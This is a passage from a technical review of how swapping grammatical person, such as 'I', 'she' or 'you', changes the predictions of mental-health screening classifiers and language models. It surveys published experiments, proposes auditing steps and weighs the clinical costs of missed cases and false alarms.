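They then compared pairs of variants that should receive different answers and measured flip accuracy, the share of pairs in which the classifier got both texts right. Flip accuracy suits these pairs better than a flip rate, which also counts flips in the wrong direction. A classifier that ignored the edits would score zero, because it would give both texts the same answer.

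An ordinary classifier scored 0.871 on the standard test, where 1 is perfect, but its flip accuracy was 0.342. Its prediction often stayed the same when a text changed from describing a current fever to describing one from last week. Van Supranes and colleagues then trained a classifier on additional edited texts to predict the attributes as well as the symptoms. Flip accuracy rose to 0.830, while the standard score barely changed (0.880). Across the methods they compared, flip accuracy correlated strongly with performance on 200 posts from other sources (0.81), while the standard score had almost no correlation with it (−0.04).

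Who has the symptom is not one of the four attributes, so the study provides no direct evidence about pronoun swaps. Its labelling rule also counts symptoms "within the speaker's vicinity", which suggests that a fever in a child at home could count as much as the writer's own. Under that rule, a swap from "he" to "I" would often call for an invariance test.

An auditor could still borrow the design and add the experiencer as a fifth attribute. The edits would need careful checking, because when two reviewers looked at samples of 100 texts, both recognised the intended recovery status in 98 of them but the intended type of evidence in only 73.

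### Third-person words in posts about autism

Grammatical person also varies between disorders in a much larger dataset. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHA*, collected 1.8 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. The posts come from users of online communities for seven disorders and from a control group who had written about everyday topics such as breakfast and shopping. The table shows how much more or less often each group used certain pronouns than the control group when posting in the communities, in percentage points of all words:

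| Group | "I" | "She" or "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | +0.30 | +1.94 |
| ADHD | +1.82 | +1.31 |
| Schizophrenia | +5.51 | −0.15 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | +6.16 | −0.61 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | +6.31 | −0.66 |
| Bipolar disorder | +7.40 | −0.35 |
| Depression | +7.50 | −0.26 |

All seven groups used "I" more than the control group, but the increase was much smaller for autism and ADHD. Only these two groups also used "she" and "he" more. Jin and colleagues think this fits parents and other caregivers writing about children, since both conditions appear early in life. The autism and ADHD groups also used more words for family members, by 1.53 and 2.38 percentage points, while the other groups were within about a third of a point of the control group.

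The pronoun counts are less certain than the family-word counts. Jin and colleagues counted pronouns in English translations produced by a language model. Chinese writers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so the model must have added some of the pronouns. The family words come from the original Chinese, so translation doesn't affect their counts.

How the researchers chose the groups probably added to the pattern. The table covers only users with at least one post containing explicit evidence, such as a diagnosis or prescribed medication. For autism and ADHD, a post about a family member's diagnosis was enough, while for the other five disorders the evidence had to concern the writer. A mother could therefore enter the autism group by writing about her autistic son, but not the depression group by writing about her depressed son. A few people may also have had a large influence,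 since in the autism communities the 8.9% of users with explicit evidence wrote 58.9% of the posts, about 50 each.

In accounts of schizophrenia, pronoun use depends heavily on whether the writer has the condition. In *Detecting Features of Interpersonal Difficulties in First-Person Accounts of Schizophrenia*, Lee, Rbeiz and colleagues (2026) compared 133 accounts by people with schizophrenia to 44 by relatives, friends and clinicians. "She" and "he" made up 0.73% of the words in the first group and 4.45% in the second, while "I" made up 8.53% and 4.30%. The 3.7-point gap for "she" and "he" is almost twice the largest difference on Weibo. A mixture of caregivers and patients could therefore produce the Weibo pattern even if autistic people used pronouns like everyone else.

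### How "third person" could come to mean autism

No published study seems to have tested whether a classifier learns this pattern and then misjudges autistic adults. The following steps are an inference from the word counts:

1. Developers collect posts from autism communities, many of them by parents who write "he", "she" and "my son".
2. They label these posts "autism", because the child has the diagnosis.
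3. During training, the classifier gives "he", "she" and "son" more weight as signs of autism, since this reduces its errors on the training posts.
4. If it also has to recognise depression or anxiety, it learns that "I" points to those disorders instead.
5. An autistic adult writes "I can't bear the noise in the office". The text contains "I" and none of the words that parents use, so the classifier gives autism a lower score than it would give a parent's description of the same problem.

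A small calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a classifier has to choose between autism and depression, and its training data contain equal numbers of posts about each. In these invented data, 70% of the autism posts and 10% of the depression posts are in the third person. Suppose also that the rest of a text's wording makes autism twice as likely as depression, and that the classifier treats wording and grammatical person as independent pieces of evidence. For a third-person text, the odds of autism against depression are

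$$2 \times \frac{0.70}{0.10} = 14$$

or a probability of 93%. For the same text in the first person, they are

$$2 \times \frac{0.30}{0.90} \approx 0.67$$

or a probability of 40%. The classifier would choose autism for the parent's version and depression for the adult's, although both describe the same symptoms.

Step 4 matters a great deal here because a classifier that only separates autism from a control group is unlikely to treat "I" as evidence against autism. The autism group on Weibo used "I" slightly more than the control group did. With such a classifier, an autistic adult's text would lack the boost from "he" and "son", but "I" wouldn't lower its score.

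Jin and colleagues trained simple classifiers of this second kind, which used only word frequencies. For autism, the classifier scored 0.967 on community posts, where 1 is perfect. It still scored 0.937 after the researchers hid the names of disorders and other clinical terms, so the remaining words were enough to identify the group. These included pronouns and family words, which may have contributed, but so may many others, such as words about schools and therapy.

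A classifier could learn the opposite from other sources of data. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) drew on 13 autism forums on Reddit, where most of the recent posts came from self-identified autistic people and were often long first-person stories. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) built its autism group from 116 users who had reported their own diagnosis. Training data from either source would include far fewer posts by parents.

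Even where many writers are parents, "I" may be a less useful cue than "he" or "she", because parents also write about themselves. In Reddit posts about a behavioural therapy for autism, I-words made up 5.2% of parents' words and 6.6% of autistic people's, according to *Applied Behavior Analysis as Treatment for Autism Spectrum Disorders*.

A developer could test for the shortcut by hiding pronouns and family words, retraining the classifier and checking whether it recognises more autistic adults. But parents and autistic adults also write about different topics. Parents may describe a child who doesn't speak yet, while autistic adults may describe a difficult office. A classifier could miss the adults because of the topic, the pronouns or both.

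A pronoun swap can help separate these explanations because it leaves the topic unchanged. In parents' posts, the auditor changes "He can't bear the noise" to "I can't bear the noise" and rewords phrases such as "my son". If the autism score falls much further than it does after matched paraphrases, the classifier is probably using grammatical person or family words. If the score hardly changes and the classifier still misses autistic adults, topic is the more likely reason. Posts about toddlers are unsuitable for this test because the swap produces sentences no one would write, such as "I am two and don't speak yet".

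## Experiments that changed grammatical person

One published study has run the pronoun swap on depression classifiers, although without clinical diagnoses. *DECK* (Novikova and Shkaruta, 2022) replaced third-person pronouns with first-person ones in tweets by people who said they had been diagnosed with depression, and the classifiers flagged about as many tweets as before. Experiments on other tasks have found larger effects of grammatical person, but most edited different pronouns or changed much more than pronouns.

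### A pronoun swap on depression classifiers

Novikova and Shkaruta trained three small language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, to tell tweets by depressed people from other tweets. They counted users as depressed if those users had announced a depression diagnosis on Twitter, and labeled all their tweets from the month before the announcement as depressed, whatever the topic. The label describes the writer, so swapping a tweet's pronouns doesn't change the label.

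In 1,303 tweets by depressed users, Novikova and Shkaruta replaced "he", "she" and "they" with "I", and changed related forms such as "him" and "their" to match. A classifier failed if it labeled the edited tweet non-depressed. They also replaced "I" with "they", "he" or "she" in 1,173 tweets by other users, where a classifier failed if it labeled the edited tweet depressed.

RoBERTa passed the first test for 86.0% of the tweets, but that figure means little by itself. A classifier that ignored pronouns completely would pass for every tweet that it had classified correctly before the edit. The change is what matters. Novikova and Shkaruta don't report it, but it follows from the accuracy and F1 scores that they give for the unedited tweets. The table shows the share of tweets that each classifier flagged as depressed:

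| Tweets | RoBERTa | ALBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed users, original | 86.0% | 81.6% | 78.0% |
| Depressed users, third person changed to "I" | 86.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| Other users, original | 33.2% | 39.8% | 27.3% |
| Other users, "I" changed to "they" | 30.9% | 39.8% | 25.6% |
| Other users, "I" changed to "he" | 30.3% | 38.6% | 24.6% |
| Other users, "I" changed to "she" | 29.8% | 37.9% | 24.4% |

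Changing the third person to "I" made a net difference of at most one tweet for RoBERTa and ALBERT, and BERT flagged 28 fewer. Removing "I" had a more consistent effect. It lowered the number of flags in eight of the nine comparisons, by up to 3.3 percentage points. The largest drop was 39 tweets, when "I" became "she" and RoBERTa classified the result. By McNemar's test, a drop of that size is statistically significant unless more than 396 of the 1,173 predictions flipped, which seems unlikely. (The test treats the tweets as independent, although some may come from the same user.)

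Novikova and Shkaruta conclude that the models rely on how often first-person pronouns occur. They base this on a correlation of 0.72 between the pass rates in these tests and the models' ordinary accuracy. But a classifier that ignored pronouns would produce the same pattern, because its pass rates would be its ordinary success rates. The comparison with the unedited tweets supports the weaker conclusion that these classifiers treat "I" as at most a slight sign of depression.

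Even the near-zero result for the third-to-first-person swap is hard to interpret. The swap leaves tweets without a third-person pronoun unchanged, so their predictions cannot flip, and the study doesn't report how many such tweets there were. Among the others, upward flips may have cancelled out downward ones. The edit was also crude because it turned every "he", "she" and "they" into "I", whoever the word referred to. The list of replacements contains no verbs, so "she sleeps" would have become "I sleeps".

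The gender swaps have a similar problem. Changing "he" to "she" altered between 3.3% and 5.5% of predictions, depending on the model, and changing "she" to "he" altered fewer than 0.4%. This difference may only mean that more of the tweets contain "he", not that the models are biased.

Novikova and Shkaruta also trained the models to distinguish tweets about depression from tweets about the other five illnesses in the dataset that Karisani and Agichtein had collected. RoBERTa and ALBERT passed every pronoun test. These tweets all contain the name of an illness, so the word "depression" may have been enough to classify them. On a third dataset, of clinical interviews, RoBERTa did hardly better than guessing even before any edit, so its pronoun tests there are uninformative.

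This experiment is the closest to the check described here, because it tested the same edit on the same kind of tool. It suggests that the swap may barely change the predictions of a small classifier trained on tweets. A larger model, or one that classifies longer texts with more pronouns, could behave quite differently.

### When human labels show which answer is wrong

Researchers can tell which prediction in a flip is wrong only if they know the right answer for at least one of the two texts. Yue and Vance had human answers for 1.25 million comments from news sites. A panel of crowd raters, usually four, had judged each comment, and it counted as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic or very toxic. By this rule, 7.6% of the comments were toxic. Yue and Vance then asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, the same question with the same definitions.

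Among the comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12.1% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your". It flagged 50.9% of those with four or more such words. Without human labels, the natural explanation would be that comments full of "you" are ruder. The labels make this unlikely, for three reasons:

- The raters reacted far less to "you". When Yue and Vance compared one rater with the majority of the others, that rater's rate of false alarms rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.
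- Haiku's false alarms also rose, from 8.3% to 42.9%, among comments in which no rater had found anything toxic, insulting or otherwise objectionable.
- The pattern held among comments of similar length, so it isn't a side effect of longer comments containing more of everything.

"You" could still occur together with something else that makes Haiku flag comments, such as open disagreement. Yue and Vance therefore edited 1,500 clearly non-toxic replies from deep inside discussions. Putting "you" into the third person lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. When another language model paraphrased the replies, Haiku flagged 26.7% of the versions that kept "you" and 18.1% of those that used the third person, so rewording alone made little difference to the overall rate. Changing "they" to "you" in comments that had contained no "you" raised the flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

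Human labels can show that a classifier's prediction is wrong, which a pronoun swap can't do alone. No rater in the study called the comment "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic. Haiku classified it as toxic, but classified "They're lecturing a fence post" as acceptable. By the raters' standard, Haiku was wrong about the original, and changing the pronoun removed the error. This holds even though nobody rated the edited version, which may not deserve the same label, since an insult to someone's face is worse than a remark about a third party. This is the clearest known case of grammatical bias because the edit identifies the cause of an error that the labels had already established.

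The standard is imperfect, because no rater objected to "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" either, and many people would call that an insult. If raters often overlooked insults addressed to "you", some of Haiku's apparent false alarms would be correct. But Yue and Vance found the same tendency on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where the raters had looked specifically for personal attacks. When asked about personal attacks, Haiku flagged harmless comments with "you" 7.8 percentage points more often than harmless comments without it.

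This bias can also create a false trend. People deep in a discussion mostly answer each other, so they say "you" more. A second-person word appeared in 23% of the non-toxic comments that opened a thread and in 61% of those six or more replies down. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply in the raters' judgments but rose by 0.93 points in Haiku's. Yue and Vance rewrote every comment that contained "you" in a 5% sample of the articles, which removed 67% of the difference between Haiku's trend and the raters'. When they compared only comments within the same thread, the rewriting removed the whole difference.

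A health classifier could go wrong in the same way. If it gave the word "I" too much weight, it would find more depression in a clinic that collects patients' diaries than in one that relies on nurses' notes, even if the patients were equally ill.

It is unclear how large such an effect would be, because the response to "you" varies with the model and the setting. Yue and Vance also tested seven smaller toxicity classifiers, each at two thresholds. Adding "you" changed their flag rates by between −0.6 and +2.7 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for Haiku. The smaller classifiers are more similar than Haiku to the ones that Novikova and Shkaruta tested. In conversations between people and chatbots, where addressing the other party is normal, "you" made no difference to Haiku's false alarms.

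The false trend among replies grew when Haiku was also given the comment that each reply was answering. Among replies where either comment addressed someone, rewriting "you" in both comments removed only 25% of the false trend. Haiku's predictions in an exchange therefore depend on more than the pronoun. For health tools, the pronoun result is a better guide to short, isolated texts than to interview transcripts or chats with a counsellor.

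### When the right answer may depend on who is speaking

Changing the person can also change how much a reader should believe. Fernandes and colleagues took 550 sentences about what someone deserves or may reasonably expect, half labelled fair and half unfair. "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" is labelled fair, and "I deserve a pet from my parents because I am not responsible" is labelled unfair. They varied the pronouns and names and added phrases such as "as a woman", which gave 27 versions of each sentence including the original, or 14,850 in all. Nine language models classified every version as fair or unfair.

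Grammatical person clearly affected how often the models classified sentences as fair. Grok 4, the most accurate of the nine models, classified third-person sentences as fair 5.3 percentage points more often than first-person sentences, and second-person sentences 7.0 points less often than first-person ones. Most of the other models also had the highest rate for third person and the lowest for second person. In the smallest model, the rates for first and third person did not differ significantly. The gap between second and third person was significant in all nine models and reached 36.3 points in one with 3 billion parameters.

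Grok 4's accuracy was almost the same in the first person (77.1%) and the third (76.8%), but it answered "fair" more often in the third. Since half of the sentences are fair and half are unfair, the extra "fair" answers were split about evenly between the two. Grok 4 accepted roughly five percentage points more of the fair claims and five points more of the unfair ones. It became more lenient, as if its threshold for "fair" were lower, but no better at telling fair claims from unfair ones. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have missed this. In a screening tool, the equivalent would be higher sensitivity and lower specificity for one grammatical person than for another.

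Gender had its own effects, often larger than those of person. All nine models called sentences about women fair more often than sentences about men, by 2.4 to 14.0 percentage points. Most models favoured sentences about non-binary people still more, by up to 29.5 points over those about men. (The paper gives that figure for both Grok 4 and Llama 8B, so one of the two may be a mistake.)

The two sets of effects are not completely separate. In the third person, "he" and "she" show gender, but the first and second person need an added phrase, as in "I, as a man, deserve". The non-binary versions include sentences that hardly anyone would write, such as "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise from their company". Part of the gender effect may therefore come from the unusual wording. Only the third-person sentences include versions with names, so the comparison between grammatical persons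 doesn't isolate the pronoun either.

Whether these differences are errors depends on whether "I deserve a raise because I work hard" and "She deserves a raise because she works hard" mean the same thing. Both give the same reason, but the first speaker stands to gain and may be exaggerating, while the second is vouching for someone else. A sensible person might well find the second more convincing. This shouldn't matter if the models were supposed to take the stated reason as true, but they were prompted only to judge whether the sentence was fair.

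The sentences with bad reasons are a better test, because being irresponsible is no reason to get a pet, whoever says it. Grok 4 was also more lenient on the unfair sentences, which makes a purely sensible explanation less likely. But Fernandes and colleagues carried the labels over from the "I" versions without asking people to judge the other versions. They also had no paraphrase control, so some of the changed answers may be ordinary instability, although instability alone can't easily explain a consistent order across most of the models.

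Health texts raise the same difficulty. A patient who writes "I am worthless" knows the feeling directly, while a nurse who reports it may also have noticed things the patient wouldn't mention.

A much smaller experiment found that models sided with the narrator more often when accounts were in the first person. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) gave Claude, GPT and Gemini models accounts of ambiguous social situations, half in the first person and half in the third. The models sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 responses to first-person accounts and 7 of 36 to third-person accounts. Chance would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten, and the situations were comparable but not identical. The study is therefore a reason to look for such an effect in health advice rather than evidence that it exists.

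Language models may rate distress as milder when it is someone else's. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) used 270 short scenarios covering 15 emotions, such as fear, guilt and pride. Eight language models rated each scenario on 17 scales, including how pleasant it was and how much effort it required. In the main experiment, the researchers asked each model to imagine that it had recently been in the situation itself. When they asked about another person instead, the models tended to rate the same negative situations as less unpleasant and less effortful. Their ratings of different emotions also moved further apart, making each emotion more stereotyped.

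The experiment doesn't show that the models made a mistake, though this result would be worrying in a screening tool. The ratings have no correct answer, and the 72 participants rated the scenarios only as if they were in them. People may well play down other people's troubles in the same way. The task also differs from screening, where a classifier that reads "I can't sleep" has to assess the writer, not imagine being the writer.

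### When grammatical person changes along with everything else

The largest medical experiment of this kind compared clinicians' third-person prose with patients' first-person stories. Singh and colleagues retold each of 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices. The first was clinical, in the second the patient worried about money and work, and in the third the patient talked about family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. Twelve open models then chose a diagnosis, test or treatment from a list of options. Because these were exam questions, the right answer was known in advance and was the same for all three voices.

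On average, the models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the second voice and 53.1% in the third. Overall, accuracy was 9.6 percentage points lower in the patients' voices (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0). All 12 models did worse, and the larger models were no less affected than the smaller ones.

It would be easy to describe this as a penalty for saying "I", but the voices differed in much more than that:

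| | Clinical voice | Patients' voices |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical person | Third | First |
| Average length | 117 words | 261 and 301 words |
| Age given as a number | 99.9% | 50.7% and 52.1% |
| At least one relevant detail added, by the main judge's count | 22.6% | 85.9% and 79.3% |
| Temperature of the model that wrote them | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences. The penalty was about the same for shorter and longer stories, and it didn't grow with the amount of added medical detail. Missing ages explained a small part of it. The researchers did not vary grammatical person separately, and they had no neutral paraphrase of the same length, written at the same temperature (the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words). They therefore describe the result as sensitivity to these particular retellings and don't attribute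 it to the patient's voice alone.

One of their cases shows how something other than the pronoun can cause the error. The patient is a shopkeeper with a form of dementia that affects behaviour and language. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In the third voice, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Only 2 of the 11 models were right, and 8 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. The models seem to have treated the phantoms as a symptom, although he denied seeing any. "He does not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" would change the grammatical person but keep the confusing image.

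An accident in the data supports the same conclusion. In 84 cases, the model that wrote the stories in the second voice had copied the original third-person exam text onto the end of the story. The tested models therefore had every fact in ordinary clinical prose, yet they still did 6.8 percentage points worse than with the clinical version, so the first-person form of the facts can't be the whole explanation. Something in the story itself seems to have misled them, though its first-person narration may have been part of that.

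Eleven models could rewrite the patients' stories as third-person clinical summaries and then answer from those, and their penalty fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points when they did. This is a promising remedy for the gap but weak evidence about grammatical person, because the prompt also told the models to remove emotions, money worries and metaphors and to use medical terms. The summaries were also much shorter than the stories. When answering, the models also received the exam question in its original wording, which accounted for part of the gain.

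Separating grammatical person from the rest would require four versions of each case:

| | Third person | First person |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical wording | "He reports an eight-month history of irritability" | "I report an eight-month history of irritability" |
| Everyday wording | "He has been short-tempered for about eight months" | "I have been short-tempered for about eight months" |

If accuracy fell from left to right, grammatical person would be affecting it. If accuracy fell only from top to bottom, the wording would be responsible. The top right version sounds odd, which would probably affect the predictions by itself, so the bottom row is a fairer test of grammatical person. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with medical cases.

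### Whether models react to grammatical person itself

The studies differ most in whether anyone knew the right answer and whether they included a control for rewording:

| Study | What changed | Was the right answer known? | Control for rewording | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novikova and Shkaruta | "He", "she" and "they" to "I", and the reverse, in tweets | Roughly, from users' own reports of a diagnosis | None | Small depression classifiers reacted little, if at all |
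| Yue and Vance | "You" to the third person, and the reverse, in online comments | Yes for the originals, from crowd raters | Paraphrases that kept "you" | Haiku wrongly treats "you" as a sign of toxicity |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Person, number, gender and names in claims about fairness | Only for the "I" versions | None | Most models were more lenient in the third person, perhaps partly with good reason |
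| Singh and colleagues | Person, wording, length and details in medical cases | Yes, from exam answers | None that isolates person | Patients' stories reduced accuracy, but the role of "I" is unknown |
| *Too Categorical to be Human* | Whether an emotional situation was the model's own or another person's | No, the ratings are subjective | None for person | Models may judge other people's distress as milder |
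| *What Did They Mean?* | First- or third-person accounts of comparable situations | No, the situations were ambiguous | None | Too small to settle anything |

Some language models react to grammatical person itself. The evidence is strong for "you", because Yue and Vance could produce or remove the errors by changing the pronoun, while paraphrasing alone had little effect. Fernandes and colleagues found the same bias against "you" in a different task and in models from other companies. They suspect that models learn it from training data in which "you" often appears in commands, warnings and quarrels. This is plausible, but neither study tested it.

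The evidence is much weaker for "she" and "I", the pair that matters in a pronoun swap. In several experiments, models answered differently in the first and third person, but the meaning or the wording had also changed. The one experiment that tested the swap on depression classifiers found almost no net change in one direction and a drop of at most 3.3 percentage points in the other. The large effects of "you" are a poor guide to the effects of "I", because "you" is linked to hostility, which a toxicity classifier is meant to detect, while the link between "I" and depression is faint.

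The direction of the effect also varied. First-person wording made models slightly less likely to accept a claim about what someone deserves, but possibly more likely to side with the narrator of a social conflict. An auditor therefore has to measure whether "I" raises or lowers the score for each tool and task.

A better version of the DECK test would provide most of what is missing. It would use only texts that are about a person whom clinicians have diagnosed and that contain a third-person pronoun for that person. Each text would have "she", "he" and "I" versions and matched paraphrases, and the auditor would count flips in each direction rather than passes. This wouldn't take an enormous dataset. If a tenth of the predictions flip and the true net shift is 3 percentage points, McNemar's test needs about 870 texts, each about a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting the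 shift.

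## What a failed check means for a screening tool

Developers whose tool fails the check usually have to decide what to do with it before anyone has run such a study. A changed prediction shows that the tool's output depends on the pronoun swap. If both versions of the text should get the same answer, one of the two predictions is wrong, but the change doesn't show which one. By itself, the change also isn't evidence of whether the person is ill.

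### How to read a failure

These steps narrow down the cause:

1. Check that the pair is well formed. If a symptom has moved to another person or the grammar is broken, the rewrite may have caused the flip.
2. Ask whether the correct answer should change. If it should, the tool may be working properly.
3. Compare the swap with paraphrases that change about as many words.
4. Look at the direction of the flips and at how far the scores move.
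5. Write each text with "she", "he", "they", a neutral noun such as "the person" and "I", so that gender and grammatical person no longer change together.
6. Run the tool on real self-reports and real informant reports (accounts by someone else, such as a parent or nurse) about people with known diagnoses.

The early steps need only careful reading and some computing, while the last needs patients and clinicians, so it makes sense to start by ruling out the explanations that are easiest to check.

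Skipping the paraphrases can lead developers to try to fix the wrong fault. Yang and colleagues repeated the Q-Pain experiment, which tests whether language models recommend pain treatment differently depending on the patient's race and gender. They found five statistically significant differences, but in four of those cases a harmless edit also had a significant effect. A developer who hadn't tested harmless edits might try to remove racial bias from a model whose main fault is that it reacts to almost any change.

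The check uses four third-person versions because none of them is a neutral reference point. *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses* describes a program trained to estimate the probability that a text was positive in tone. The estimate was about 5 percentage points lower with female pronouns than with male ones, and about 10 points lower with gender-neutral pronouns. Anyone who compared only "she" with "they" would have concluded that the program favoured women.

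An auditor can also vary gender while keeping the text in the first person. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) did this with one set of neurological symptoms, running each version 30 times on three language models. When the patient was 25, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room in 97% of answers to men and 7% of answers to women. At 38 it recommended the emergency room every time. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it to 93% of men and 73% of women aged 38, but to 100% of patients who didn't mention their gender, so the result without gender didn't fall between the other two. At 65 none of the models showed a gap, so an auditor who tested only that age would have found no difference. A gap as large as 97% to 7% would need a very good medical reason, though a difference isn't automatically a mistake, because some neurological diseases are more common in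 one sex.

A test of pronouns alone should keep first names the same. *EQUITRIAGE* compared swapping gender and name together with swapping gender alone. When only the gender changed and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the two versions different levels of urgency, it rated the woman as less urgent 1.57 times as often as the man. Gemini-3-Flash showed this pattern only when the name changed too.

Only the last step can show which predictions are wrong, and developers will rarely find the answer in published work. *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa* cites a review of 52 articles on language processing in mental health, none of which broke down its models' results by demographic group. The step also requires many patients. An auditor needs about 140 ill people with each kind of report to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 65%. If 8% of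 people have the condition, the auditor would have to screen about 1,750 people per group.

### One flip with two possible explanations

Take the woman who has stopped seeing her friends, whose invented score rose from 0.44 to 0.57 when "she" became "I". Suppose the tool looks for depression in the person described, so both versions should get the same answer. Suppose also that the rewrite is sound, and that pronoun swaps raise scores consistently while paraphrases don't. The auditor then writes all five versions of this sentence and of several hundred others. The other sentences follow the same pattern as this one, which could look like either column:

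| Version | If gender is the cause | If grammatical person is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| "She" | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| "He" | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| "They" | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| "The person" | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| "I" | 0.57 | 0.57 |

In the gender column, only "she" stands out. The auditor collects nurses' notes about 300 people whom clinicians have diagnosed with depression, half of them women. The tool flags 75% of the men and 60% of the women. This points to demographic bias, because ill women are less likely than ill men to get an assessment. If the tool had flagged both groups equally often, its reaction to "she" would still be a fault, but something else in the real notes would be offsetting it.

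In the other column, gender hardly matters and every third-person version scores low. The auditor finds that the tool flags 80% of depressed people who write about themselves but only 65% of those described by someone else, with no difference between women and men. Grammatical bias probably explains part of this gap, since changing the pronouns alone lowered the scores. The rest may arise because informant reports contain less evidence of depression, as a nurse doesn't know everything a patient feels.

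The first four steps would have given the same results in both cases, so an auditor who stopped there could not have known whether the tool fails women or fails anyone who relies on another person's report.

### What the difference means for 10,000 people

Suppose that 10,000 people go through screening and that 8% of them, or 800, are depressed. The specificity is 90% for self-reports and 94% for informant reports, because a tool that gives lower scores also raises fewer false alarms. All these figures are invented:

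| | Self-reports | Informant reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 65% |
| Specificity | 90% | 94% |
| Depressed people flagged | 640 | 520 |
| Depressed people missed | 160 | 280 |
| False alarms | 920 | 552 |
| Share of flagged people who are depressed | 41% | 49% |
| Share of all predictions that are correct | 89.2% | 91.7% |

By the last two measures, the tool works better on informant reports. Its flags are more often right, and it makes 832 errors instead of 1,080. Yet it misses 120 more depressed people, an increase of 75%. Because most people are healthy, a modest fall in the false alarm rate can outweigh a large rise in the rate of missed cases when all errors count equally.

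The informant reports miss those 120 people but produce 368 fewer false alarms, or about three fewer for each person missed. They are therefore the better source only if missing one depressed person does less harm than three false alarms. That seems unlikely if a false alarm leads to nothing worse than a conversation with a clinician.

### The harm from each kind of error

Novikova and Shkaruta warn that a missed case can lead to late help, no help or, at worst, a preventable suicide. The harm is greater if people take an unflagged result as proof of health. A parent who hears that the screening "found nothing" may stop asking questions, yet in the example, 280 of the 8,928 people the tool leaves unflagged on informant reports are depressed, or about one in 32.

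False alarms do harm as well. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) mention distress and premature clinical decisions in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*. They also warn that others could use such tools to monitor vulnerable people outside medicine, which may lead to discrimination. False alarms also take up clinicians' time. If each assessment lasts half an hour, the 920 false alarms among the self-reports take up 460 hours that clinicians could have spent on ill people on the waiting list.

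Even a correct flag can hurt someone. Novikova and Shkaruta point out that an accurate classifier could use public tweets to reveal a person's depression without their consent. Making a tool fairer or more accurate doesn't reduce this risk.

### When to withhold a result

One simple rule is for the tool to give no result when the score is close to the threshold, where small changes in wording are most likely to change the prediction. Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) treat scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as uncertain in their study of anxiety in children, *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*. A tool that gave no result in that range would give none for either version of the sentence about the woman and her friends.

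Withholding results can affect groups unequally. Across the five age groups that Ive and colleagues studied, an average of 29% of the predictions for girls were uncertain, compared with 24% for boys. A clinic that did nothing further for these children would neglect a larger share of girls than boys. A withheld result therefore needs a follow-up, such as a questionnaire or a phone call. The study's models were right only about 61% of the time, so a better tool should withhold fewer results.

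If the original and swapped versions of a text should get the same answer but don't, the clinic can send the case to a clinician. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, the tool flagged 300 originals and another 90 only after the swap. Sending those 90 to a clinician as well would raise the number of assessments from 300 to 390. This costs less than retraining the tool, but it works only if the clinic has enough staff.

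Some texts should go to a clinician regardless of their score. Novikova and Shkaruta added sentences about suicide to their test texts, some expressing a wish to die and others denying it. A classifier passed if its confidence in depression didn't fall after an added wish to die or rise after an added denial. The three classifiers passed only 56% to 70% of these tests, and each did worse on them than on tests of other symptoms. These are small models from 2022, but nobody should assume a newer tool handles such sentences properly without testing it.

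If the tool clearly works worse on informant reports, the safest choice is to use it only on self-reports. Performance can fall sharply on an unfamiliar kind of text. RoBERTa, one of the classifiers that Novikova and Shkaruta trained on tweets, had an F1 score of 79.7% on other tweets from the same source and 37.5% on clinical interviews. The interviews were hard to classify even for a model trained on them, so the change of text type doesn't explain the whole drop. Young children and people with advanced dementia often can't write about themselves, so a clinic that used the tool only on self-reports would still need another way to screen them.

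### Hiding the words

The obvious remedy is to remove the words that cause the flips. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini-3-Flash had a flip rate of 11.7% when the prompt included the patient's name, age and gender, and 0.5% when it left them out. Repeating identical questions changed 0.4% of the model's answers, so the remaining flip rate was barely above its ordinary variation. Its agreement with the urgency levels hospital staff had assigned fell by only 2.3% in relative terms.

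The low flip rate is expected, because the two versions of each case differed only in gender and name, and hiding both made them nearly identical. It shows that the differing words were removed, but not that the model is equally good at recognising urgent cases in women and men, since other details may still put one group at a disadvantage. The same limit applies when a developer replaces both "she" and "I" with one placeholder and then repeats the pronoun-swap check.

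In *EQUITRIAGE*, asking the language models to reason step by step raised the flip rate for four of the five models and reduced agreement with the hospital staff for all five.

### Training the classifier to ignore the edit

Garg and colleagues provided an influential early comparison of training methods. Besides blindness (the placeholder) and counterfactual augmentation (the edited copies), they tested counterfactual logit pairing, which penalises the classifier during training whenever it scores the two versions differently. The training procedure tries to make this total as small as possible:

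$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{Unif}[\Phi(x)]}\, |g(x) - g(x')|$$

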